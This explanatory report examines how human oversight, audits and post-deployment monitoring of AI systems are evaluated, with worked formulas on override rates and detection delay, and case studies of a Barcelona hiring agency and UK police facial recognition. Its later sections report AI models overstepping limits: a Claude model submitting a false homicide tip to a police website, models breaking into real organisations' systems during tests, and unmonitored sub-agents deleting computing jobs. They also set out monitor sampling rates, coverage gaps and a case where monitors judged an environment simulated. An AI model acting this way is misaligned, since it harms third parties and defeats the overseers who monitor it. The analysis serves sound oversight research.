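### Whether required oversight gives false assurance

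Green cites the Allegheny study but concludes that the great majority of the evidence suggests human overseers do not reliably catch errors. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions departed from risk scores, but often to detain people the tool had recommended releasing. The usual remedies have not worked well either. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green considers it more promising to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the advice.

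Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm in two ways if the overseers are unreliable. It reassures the public that a flawed system is safe to use, and it shifts blame onto the staff who operate it, as in Elish's moral crumple zones. In Green's example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they had put such a tool into use.

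Green proposes requiring agencies to justify a system in writing before adopting it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval. The proposal goes beyond improving oversight because Green argues that even perfect overseers would not make an unjust use of a system acceptable, and might make that use harder to oppose.

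Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that institutions should not take overseers' reliability for granted, but is more cautious about drawing a general conclusion. Researchers still dispute how strong overseers' biases are, and the answer probably varies with the task and the overseer's expertise. Laux therefore wants overseers' incentives and competence tested in each local use, and institutions designed on the assumption that overseers will make mistakes. For example, an institution might require several people to make a decision together, or rotate its outside auditors to keep them from becoming too close to the developer.

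On a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), Laux described an organisation that gives an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks a box to confirm the overseer has been instructed. He said he would have to test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions worked. He acknowledged that such testing is slow and expensive, while checklists are cheap and easy to apply widely. In *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum expect future compliance checks under the AI Act to fall between checklists and empirical testing. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, called for it to require randomised trials of oversight for high-risk systems.

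The harder objection to testing is that it requires someone to know the right answer. Laux notes that deaths and injuries make good benchmarks, but that people disagree about what counts as a fair decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) adds that for many decisions it may be impossible to identify the unbiased outcome, so it is difficult to prove that an overseer deferred too much. This limits what tests can cover, but it is a poor reason not to test. A benefits agency, for example, can often establish from wage records whether a claim was honest.

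### Why the override rate says little

The rate at which staff override a system combines good overrides with bad ones, so it can't replace a test of whether they catch errors. Many organisations already record this rate, which makes it tempting to use instead of a test. Green notes that some official guidance encourages this by treating very frequent agreement as a sign that no real oversight is taking place.

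Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which an overseer has to pick out signs of a problem from ordinary activity. Suppose that a system is wrong in a share *p* of cases. Its overseers catch a share *d* of the errors, and they wrongly override a share *f* of the correct outputs. Then:

Override rate = *p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

Here *p·d* is the contribution of justified overrides, and (1 − *p*)·*f* is the contribution of unjustified ones. Two offices might each review 10,000 yes-or-no decisions from a system that is wrong 5% of the time, so each office would have 500 errors to catch.

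| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught (*d*) | 40% | 90% |
| Share of correct outputs overridden (*f*) | 3% | 0.37% |
| Errors caught | 200 | 450 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 285 | 35 |
| **Override rate** | **4.85%** | **4.85%** |
| Wrong decisions after review | 585 | 85 |

The two offices have the same override rate, but Office A makes almost seven times as many wrong decisions. Office A would have done better to accept every output, since the system alone would have made only 500 wrong decisions. An office that overrode 4.85% of outputs at random would report the same rate.

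If every mistake counts equally, oversight reduces errors only when *p·d* is larger than (1 − *p*)·*f*, where *p* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* is the share of those errors that overseers catch, and *f* is the share of correct outputs they override. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, overseers who catch 40% of its errors do more harm than good once they override more than about 2.1% of its correct outputs. If the system were wrong only 1% of the time, the limit would fall to about 0.4%. Overseers of more accurate systems therefore need to be better at telling errors from correct outputs.

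When the error rate is known, the override rate limits how many errors overseers can have caught. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and staff override 1% of its outputs, they have caught at most a fifth of the errors. To learn more, an evaluator needs cases with known answers. Experiments include these by design, and an organisation can get them by adding seeded cases (cases with a known error) to its normal workflow.

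### What laboratory tasks leave out

Catch rates from an experiment may not carry over to an office, even if the participants are professionals, partly because the workloads differ. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified CV to imitate real screening, but their participants had only four rounds to complete and no queue of cases waiting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when staff have to approve every decision, pressure to process more cases turns review into rubber-stamping. Fatigue adds to this over a full shift, and Laux notes that some overseers become tired of the task or bored by it.

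Experiments also leave out most of the pressure that managers exert. Participants who reject the advice do not have to explain a missed target afterwards. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly, and the bankers and recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's interviews were already inclined to put their employer first. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer lacks the time, evidence or authority to do the job. It recommends explicit tests of reviewing power. These tests would have to take place under normal working conditions. Interviews with people who oversee AI agents at work can help identify these pressures, but cannot measure how many errors reviewers miss.

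Long periods without errors are perhaps the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. People are poor at staying alert during passive monitoring, as Gaube and colleagues note, and they can lose the skills to recognise a mistake if they rarely do the work themselves. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and an overseer reviews 30 cases a day, an error will come up about once every 33 working days. By contrast, Wilson and colleagues' participants finished in about 25 minutes, and two of the three sets of recommendations they saw were biased.

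## Audits that follow decisions through a whole organisation

Records from a working office can show how people make decisions with real queues and real managers, which laboratory tasks leave out. An auditor with such records can follow cases from the first decision to the last and see where people drop out. This matters because small disadvantages multiply across stages. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of men's rate, no single stage looks alarming, but women pass all three at 73% of men's rate (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

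Eticas, the organisation whose child-welfare audit stayed unpublished for six years, released an audit of this kind in August 2026. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined Barcelona Activa, a city council agency that matches job seekers with employers' vacancies. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The audit used about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

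### Seven stages from vacancy to employer

| Stage | Who decides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | Employer | A procedure for checking the requirements for bias |
| 2. The agency assigns it to an analyst | Agency | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords | Analyst | A record of the keywords |
| 4. The analyst searches the platform | Analyst and TalentClue | A record of the filters used; access to the matching method |
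| 5. The platform returns some profiles | TalentClue | A record of who was left out |
| 6. The analyst picks a shortlist | Analyst | Criteria, and reasons for each choice |
| 7. The employer interviews and hires | Employer | Systematic information on the outcome |

TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. The agency does not record which filters they use, so it cannot find out whether an analyst ever excluded women or older people from a search. A single analyst handles each vacancy from the search to the shortlist, and the agency has no mechanism for reviewing that person's choices. Most stages of the process had no safeguards for an evaluator to check.

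### Comparing selection rates

Galdón-Clavell's main measure is the disparate impact ratio, which compares how often two groups get through a stage:

Disparate impact ratio = selection rate of the group of concern ÷ selection rate of the reference group

The ratio divides a group's shortlisting rate by that of the group with the highest rate. For roles paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women's entries and 9.45% of men's, a ratio of 0.786. This is just below 0.80, the warning level in the US hiring guideline that Selbst and colleagues discuss. Neither EU nor Spanish law sets such a number, and Galdón-Clavell treats it as a benchmark, not a legal finding. Shortlisting 13 more of every 10,000 women's entries would have raised the ratio to 0.80.

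Most of the gender gaps are statistically significant. However, the usual tests assume that entries are independent, which is doubtful when the same people appear more than once, so the audit probably understates the uncertainty.

### Similar totals, different rates within them

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of hired candidates, a difference that was not statistically significant. Women's hiring rate was about 93% of men's. Shortlisting rates looked less even when Galdón-Clavell split them by type of role and by age.

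| Group of entries | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Roles from €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Roles over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time roles | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time roles | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Gaps also appeared within sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. Their share fell in three other sectors, rose in healthcare, and did not change significantly in the remaining fifteen. The average minimum salary was €1,147 lower for vacancies matched to women than for those matched to men, and it was lower for women in 15 of the 20 sectors.

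The half a million entries included no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. Galdón-Clavell suggests that they may not have registered, that searches or employers may have excluded them, or that someone may have cut them from the data. Their complete absence from so many entries looks more like a cut-off in the data than discrimination. The agency could settle the question by checking whether it has ever registered anyone in that age group.

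The results for the smallest groups are less certain. Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates, compared with 11.89% of men's entries, and Galdón-Clavell calls this indicative, not conclusive. The agency forwarded none of the 285 to employers, but it forwarded only about 0.5% of Spanish candidates' entries, and at that rate only one or two would have been expected.

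The audit's figures for candidates from outside the EU cannot both be right. It lists 242 such candidates and gives the share forwarded to employers as 0.077%, which would be less than one person.

### Which findings needed evidence about the organisation

Galdón-Clavell concludes that testing the automated component alone can be insufficient, and that a check of overall selection rates, like those under New York City's hiring-audit law, would have found the system fair. The data support a narrower conclusion, because the gaps by salary, working hours and age appear when the outcome data are divided more finely, which an auditor could do with the same spreadsheet and without knowing how the agency works. Even without dividing the data, an auditor would have found a problem by comparing shortlisting rates instead of hiring rates, since men's shortlisting rate in 2017 was about 6.5 percentage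 points higher than women's.

The reassuring hiring total is also based on the weakest records. The agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions, so its count of hired candidates is probably incomplete.

Other findings required examining the organisation. Outcome data alone would not reveal that analysts choose keywords without recording them, that they give no reasons for leaving a candidate out, or that the agency has no way to notice discrimination by an employer. Detecting the drop in women's share in real estate required records from two successive stages, which is more than outcome data alone but less than an examination of the organisation.

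Interpreting the gaps also requires knowing the procedure. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time roles because analysts, not candidates, do the matching. Yet one of the audit's charts describes the salary bands as those of the roles candidates applied for. If candidates did apply, their preferences could account for part of the gap.

Galdón-Clavell acknowledges that the audit cannot separate the possible causes. The mix of candidates, the platform's filtering and the analysts' choices may all have contributed, and the data contain nothing about skills or work experience. Analysts shortlisted candidates with higher educational qualifications about 40% less often than high school graduates, and women were a majority in several of the higher categories, so some of the gender gap could reflect a reluctance to put forward overqualified people. Galdón-Clavell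 mostly split the data by one characteristic at a time, which cannot rule this out.

The audit's inconsistent figures for missing data add to the doubt. It reports that 24% of records have no gender recorded, but it also counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which would leave at most about 3% with no gender recorded.

The auditor could have narrowed down the causes with two experiments. One was to give several analysts the same vacancy and compare their shortlists. The other was to enter pairs of fictitious profiles that differed only in sex and check whether the platform ranked them differently, which would not have required access to its code.

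The audit is broad, but it covers little of accountability in Bovens's sense. Its funding restricted it to bias and fairness, so Galdón-Clavell marked governance as a risk to follow up but did not assess it. The audit does not examine whether a rejected candidate could get an explanation, or whether the city council had ever questioned the agency about its searches.

### Supplier secrecy as a finding

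Auditors often mention a lack of access as a limitation of their work, but Galdón-Clavell also treats it as a finding. Neither the agency nor the auditor had access to TalentClue's matching method, the weight it gives to different signals, or any fairness tests the company had run. An agency in this position cannot explain to a court or a candidate why a search left somebody out.

This is one of the audit's firmest findings, because it would hold even if every gap between men and women had an innocent cause. But it does not establish who is to blame. An evaluator would need the contract and the correspondence to tell whether the supplier refused a request or the agency never made one.

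Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies make access to documentation, operational data and test results a condition of purchase. The city council has since addressed some of this in a protocol for algorithmic systems, which has sections on data rights and transparency in contracts and on audits (Ayuntamiento de Barcelona, 2023). The protocol appeared after the period that the audit covers, and a protocol for new purchases does not by itself reopen an existing contract.

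The auditor, Eticas, has an interest in some of these conclusions because it sells audits. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring supported by independent evaluation providers, which would create work for organisations like Eticas. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, also lists Eticas as a partner in the project that funded the audit.

Eticas also keeps part of its own method private. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) lists risks and includes one fully worked example, but omits most of the thresholds Eticas uses to grade how serious a problem is. A client who wanted to challenge a grade could face much the same difficulty as Barcelona Activa has with TalentClue. The Barcelona ratios, however, do not depend on those thresholds, and readers can recompute them from the published rates.

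### Checking police facial recognition against legal and ethical criteria

An audit can also start from a list of requirements instead of case records. In *A Sociotechnical Audit*, Radiya-Dixit (2022) drew up 41 yes-or-no questions about police use of facial recognition in England and Wales. The questions are based on law, official guidance, existing research and conversations with 35 people from the police, government, universities and campaign groups. They cover much that the Barcelona audit left out, including whether an ethics committee can veto the project and whether people harmed by it have a route to redress beyond judicial review and ordinary complaints.

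Radiya-Dixit applied the questions to three deployments. South Wales Police used live facial recognition, which compares passing faces with a watchlist, between 2017 and 2019. The Metropolitan Police ran ten live trials in London between 2016 and 2019. South Wales Police also tested a mobile phone version from December 2021 to March 2022. The table shows how many criteria each deployment met.

| Part of the audit | South Wales, live | London, live | South Wales, phone |
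|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standards (19 questions) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Technical reliability (5) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human decision-making (8) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Expertise and oversight (9) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total (41)** | **3** | **1** | **7** |

The explanations for the scores are more informative than the totals. South Wales Police had an ethics committee, but 63% of attendees at its meetings belonged to the force, and none was an independent expert in human rights or data protection. An inspector who asked only whether a committee existed would have missed this.

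The technical questions also show how the choice of measure can make a system look better than it is. Police forces often report the false positive rate, meaning the share of all scanned people whom the system wrongly matches. In Radiya-Dixit's example, a system scans 10,000 people and produces ten matches, of which seven are wrong. The false positive rate is 0.07%, but only 30% of the matches are correct. The share of correct matches was 24% in the South Wales live deployments and 19% in London. Officers reviewed the matches before acting. Of the matches they accepted and then checked by approaching the person, 69% were correct in South Wales and 36% in London.

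Because Radiya-Dixit relied on public information and scored any unknown answer as "no", the low totals do not mean that the police did almost everything wrong. The Metropolitan Police had tested its system for bias internally but did not publish the results, so it got the same score as a force that had never run a test. This scoring is reasonable in an audit of whether the public can hold the police to account, but it makes the totals a poor guide to what happened inside the force.

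The scoring also gave no credit for partly meeting a criterion and counted every question equally, so publishing documents in immigrant languages was worth as much as proving that facial recognition was strictly necessary. Some questions set a higher bar than the law, although Radiya-Dixit describes the whole set as minimum ethical and legal standards. Radiya-Dixit also revised some questions after trying them on the same three cases, so the results are not an independent test of the questionnaire.

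Radiya-Dixit supports a ban on police facial recognition in public spaces and says that a commitment to challenging harmful technologies shaped the audit. They say that a good score should not count as approval to use the technology. The audit can therefore expose failings but cannot approve a deployment, which gives a police force less reason to cooperate. A later conference paper on the same work, by Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023), presents the audit as a tool that outsiders can use without the force's cooperation.

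Galdón-Clavell's Barcelona audit drew on years of case records but did not evaluate oversight or redress. Radiya-Dixit's police audit evaluated both, but mostly from documents, which may not match what officers do on the street.

### How an audit goes out of date

An audit's result can depend heavily on when it is done. In the Barcelona data, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to about 1.3 in 2022, although Galdón-Clavell found no record of a retrained model or any deliberate intervention.

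The gap shrank partly because shortlisting rates for both sexes fell from about 18% to about 9%, which would halve the gap by itself. The rates may have fallen because more candidates were competing for each vacancy. But the gap shrank by four-fifths, so women's position relative to men's probably improved as well. Galdón-Clavell could not determine why. The 2017 figure covers only September to December. Even the newest data were more than four years old by the end of 2026, so the audit provides little evidence of how the agency works now.

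Police facial recognition has also changed since 2022. Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, which published Radiya-Dixit's audit, later welcomed independent tests that found that accuracy had improved substantially, but said that fairness, transparency and accountability still needed work.

In September 2024 the Metropolitan Police adopted a revised policy that limits live facial recognition to three kinds of operation and sets criteria for who can be on a watchlist. Two people challenged it in court, including Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped earlier that year after the system matched him to a picture of his brother. According to the press summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the judges found the policy clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court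 challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants were set to appeal.

An auditor who repeated Radiya-Dixit's questions today might therefore give the Metropolitan Police better marks for its rules on watchlists and locations. The ruling affects few of the other questions, because the claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality or rely on the duty to promote equality. The judges also assessed the design of the policy as written, not whether officers follow it in operation. Thompson's stop is not evidence of whether they do, because it happened before the policy existed.

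The legal background may soon change again. Radiya-Dixit criticised the lack of a specific law on police facial recognition. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, the Home Office promises such a law, along with independent testing for bias and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules.

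## Monitoring records and incident reports

Monitoring after deployment can show what has changed since the last audit. For example, the benefits agency might recheck a sample of each week's withheld payments or track how many claimants win their appeals.

### Six kinds of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), divides monitoring into six categories. The table gives a question for each category and something the benefits agency could measure to answer it.

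| Category | Question | What the benefits agency could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | How many of the top-ranked claims prove fraudulent |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Hours when the ranking is unavailable or wage records fail to load |
| Human factors | Can people understand the system, and is its output good? | Time per claim, and whether caseworkers can explain a score |
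| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | Unauthorised access to claimants' records |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | Whether the agency told claimants about the ranking |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Whether eligible people stop claiming |

The categories overlap. In Allegheny County, a database fault (operational) produced wrong risk scores (functionality), which call workers then had to notice (human factors).

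The report grew out of three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues started with 23 papers, then followed citations and participants' suggestions until they had 87. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme.

The result is a list of what practitioners and researchers find difficult. It does not estimate how many organisations monitor their systems or how many faults they miss. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest the subject may be relatively underexplored.

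### What gets in the way

Some of the obstacles concern incentives. Rao and colleagues list competitive pressure, administrative work, and the low priority organisations across the industry give to transparency. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) similarly argues that AI companies compete on fast releases and benchmark scores at the expense of oversight. A benefits agency has no competitors, but it may be reluctant to look for faults because finding one could oblige it to repay claimants.

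Information also fails to reach people who could use it. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless those customers monitor their use and report what they learn. They can't always do so, because activity logs may contain personal data that they can't legally share without consent. One workshop participant did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

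Rao and colleagues treat who should monitor as an unresolved question. In the benefits case, the software company can see when an update changed the scores, while the agency can see which claimants won their appeals. Tracing a fault to the update might require both sets of records. The AI Act gives both organisations monitoring duties, but each could still assume that the other would notice a problem. Another workshop participant said it was unclear what organisations planned to do once they had found an anomaly.

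People who monitor a system also need to agree on what counts as a fault. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in its false alarms. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, under which a given score means the same risk for every group, and both claims could be true of the same data.

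Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors first set limits, such as a maximum disparity, and then continuously estimate the risk that the system is violating them. The estimates must include uncertainty because the data are noisy and the correct answer to a case may arrive late or never.

### Measuring the monitoring

A monitoring report with no faults in it may describe an excellent system or a team that examined very little. To tell which, an evaluator has to ask how good the monitoring is. Five measures help:

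- **Coverage:** the share of decisions that a person or program examines.
- **Sensitivity:** the share of faults in those decisions that the person or program notices.
- **Detection delay:** how long a fault lasts before the organisation discovers it.
- **Time to act:** the time from discovery until the organisation stops the fault and tells the people affected.
- **Recorded change:** a documented alteration to the system or procedures in response to the fault.

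Coverage and sensitivity allow a rough forecast of the detection delay:

Expected wait for the first detection = 1 ÷ (*N* × *q* × *c* × *s*)

Here *N* is the number of decisions per day, *q* is the share that are faulty, *c* is coverage and *s* is sensitivity. Suppose a system makes 2,000 decisions a day and 0.1% of them are faulty, or two a day. Reviewers examine 2% of the decisions, or 40 a day, and notice half of the faults they see. The expected wait until they notice a fault is 1 ÷ (2,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.5) = 50 days, by which time the system has made about 100 faulty decisions.

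The number of faults that pass before the first detection is 1 ÷ (*c* × *s*), where *c* is coverage and *s* is sensitivity, so it does not depend on how many decisions the system makes. With 20,000 decisions a day and the same coverage and sensitivity, the first detection would come after five days, but about 100 faults would still have occurred. Coverage and sensitivity also matter equally. An agency could review half as many decisions and still detect faults as quickly if the extra time for each one doubled the share of faults that reviewers notice.

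Fifty days is an average, and the actual wait could be much longer. The chance that reviewers have found nothing after *t* days is roughly e^(−*t*/50), which is 37% after 50 days and 5% after 150. A clean record is therefore weak evidence. If reviewers examine 2,000 decisions over 50 days and find no faults, they can be 95% confident only that the fault rate is below about 0.3%, which is three times the rate in the example.

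The calculation assumes that faults occur independently and at a steady rate, and that reviewers choose decisions at random and are equally likely to notice any fault. It ignores complaints, which may expose a fault sooner. It also assumes that the organisation recognises a problem as soon as a reviewer notices one fault, which is often unrealistic, as the Allegheny County case showed. If the organisation had to notice three faults before suspecting a pattern, the expected wait would be 150 days.

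Targeted review can shorten the wait without adding work. Suppose the agency suspects that claims with irregular wages, a tenth of the total, contain most of the faults. It still reviews 40 decisions a day, and two faults still occur each day.

| How the agency uses its 40 daily reviews | Expected wait if 80% of faults are in the suspected tenth | Expected wait if all faults are elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
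| At random | 50 days | 50 days |
| 30 in the suspected tenth, 10 elsewhere | 8 days | 180 days |
| All in the suspected tenth | 6 days | No detection |

Reviewing only the suspected tenth of claims reduces the number of faults that pass from about 100 to about 13 if the agency has guessed correctly, but its reviewers will never find the fault if the guess is wrong. Keeping some random reviews prevents this, although ten random reviews a day would take about six months to reveal a fault in the other claims.

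### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about the case.

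The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (date from CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to the department.

The 81 days between the tip and the notification include both the detection delay and part of the time to act. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the incident more than two months after it happened. If that is right, detection took at least three-quarters of the 81 days, and Anthropic told the police within about 19 days of finding out.

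Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared two days after the notification. It sorts the company's findings into four categories, one of which is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. Anthropic says that the cases had minimal real-world impact and that it notified every government agency involved. It does not name the organisations and limits the detail about each case, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These reasons are reasonable, but the omissions make the company's account harder for outsiders to check.

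Perhaps no monitor examined the model's actions in July, which would be a failure of coverage, or perhaps one examined them and raised no alarm, which would be a failure of sensitivity. An evaluator could not tell which from the length of the delay and would need the monitoring records for that session. Monitoring customers would not have helped in either case, because the model was working for Anthropic itself.

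Fortune reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. This might prevent another false tip but would not help the company notice one sooner.

### Eleven months without a safeguard

Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs that check exchanges with its models and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a long gap in the classifiers' coverage, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes in detail.

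From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms through which contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers.

A setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking. It had also switched off the logging, so no record of suspicious exchanges reached a reviewer. The classifiers covered none of this traffic, which makes the wait in the formula infinite. Someone who checked the alerts from these platforms would have found none, just as they would have if every contractor had behaved well.

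Anthropic's periodic assessment of its own risks also missed the gap. The company had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 report. It has since corrected the report's rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people sent during the gap. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

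This is fairly reassuring, but reading flagged conversations can only reveal false alarms. To estimate how many dangerous conversations the search missed, staff would need to read a sample of those it did not flag. They could also check what share of the red-teaming conversations it caught, since these work much like seeded cases. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it also concludes that similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely to exist.

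The response to another failure on the same platforms was much faster. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, and the access stayed open for several weeks. After an outsider alerted Anthropic in April 2026, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes. An evaluator who measured only that response time would miss the weeks of open access before it.

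### How much a company monitors

Anthropic also monitors how its own staff and systems use its models by having other models review samples of the traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists the sampling rates. The last column shows the formula's results under the generous assumption that the monitor detects every fault in the traffic it reviews.

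| Internal traffic | Share monitored | Faults expected by the first detection |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning in common agent software | 100% | 1 |
| Other extended reasoning where the model uses tools | 5% | 20 |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | 4 |
| Other traffic where the model uses tools | 0.2% | 500 |
| All other traffic | 0.02%, inconsistently | 5,000 |

These figures probably overstate the problem for agents that work for hours, because these agents make many separate calls to the model and the monitor may need to sample only one suspicious call.

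Still, the low sampling rates mattered. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access, after a configuration error left it open. These incidents were the main reason the August report raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misbehaving models, and according to ai.rud.is, all of them occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

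More sampling alone might not have been enough. Anthropic later checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

Some internal use had no monitoring. In one case that ai.rud.is describes, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started several sub-agents, one of which deleted a large number of computing jobs. People discovered the unmonitored agents only because of the damage. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but cannot confirm this because it has no record of what the agents did. Gaps in monitoring can leave an organisation unable to explain its conduct even after it discovers a problem.

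Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, says the company has extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents. An evaluator could check this change to the monitoring by comparing new sampling rates with those in the table.

### Why incident counts mislead

The number of incidents an organisation reports depends on more than how often things go wrong:

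Reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share reported

In the example with 2,000 decisions a day, the system produces about 730 faults a year. Reviewers who examine 2% of decisions and notice half of the faults in them would detect about 7. If the agency hired more reviewers and examined 10%, they would detect about 37. Anyone who compared the two annual totals might conclude that the system had become five times worse, although only the monitoring had changed.

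On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. The scan had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and they recorded a fourth break-in, from January.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other incidents of similar or worse severity. The total had risen from three to four because Anthropic had searched more thoroughly, so finding no fifth incident is now stronger evidence that there wasn't one than it would have been in July.

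A more thorough search also showed that incidents had gone undetected for longer than previously known. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest incident, which the company dated to April 2026, had gone undetected for about three months. The incident from January had gone undetected for about seven months. The letter also pointed out that Anthropic began its review two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents.

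Public databases add further distortions. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each database uses its own criteria, and quote a workshop participant who complained that the incidents recorded depend heavily on news coverage. Company disclosure also affects what is recorded. One entry in the OECD's database, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), describes the findings of Anthropic's August risk report. The entry exists because Anthropic published its assessment, so a company that kept its assessment private would have had no such entry.

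For the same reason, silence from other companies is not evidence that their safeguards work. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. The rivals may have had no such failures, not looked for them, or decided not to disclose them.

An incident count is more useful if the organisation also publishes how many cases it examined, what it counted as an incident, and how each incident was discovered. An outsider's tip revealed the contractors' misuse of the key, the deleted jobs revealed the unmonitored agents, and a search after a competitor's disclosure found the break-ins. Anthropic's routine monitoring had not caught any of them first.

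## Compliance studies and audits by public authorities

When disclosure is voluntary, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing has nothing to report. A law can require disclosure, but someone has to check that organisations obey it. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, is the best-studied example. Researchers have counted how many employers publish what the law requires and examined the quality of the results. State auditors have examined the city agency that enforces the law.

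### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City began enforcing its law on automated employment decision tools in July 2023. According to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use a covered tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about that audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

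New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor that must include a test for disparate impact. The auditor calculates the disparate impact ratio, the measure Galdón-Clavell used in Barcelona, for groups defined by race and sex. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

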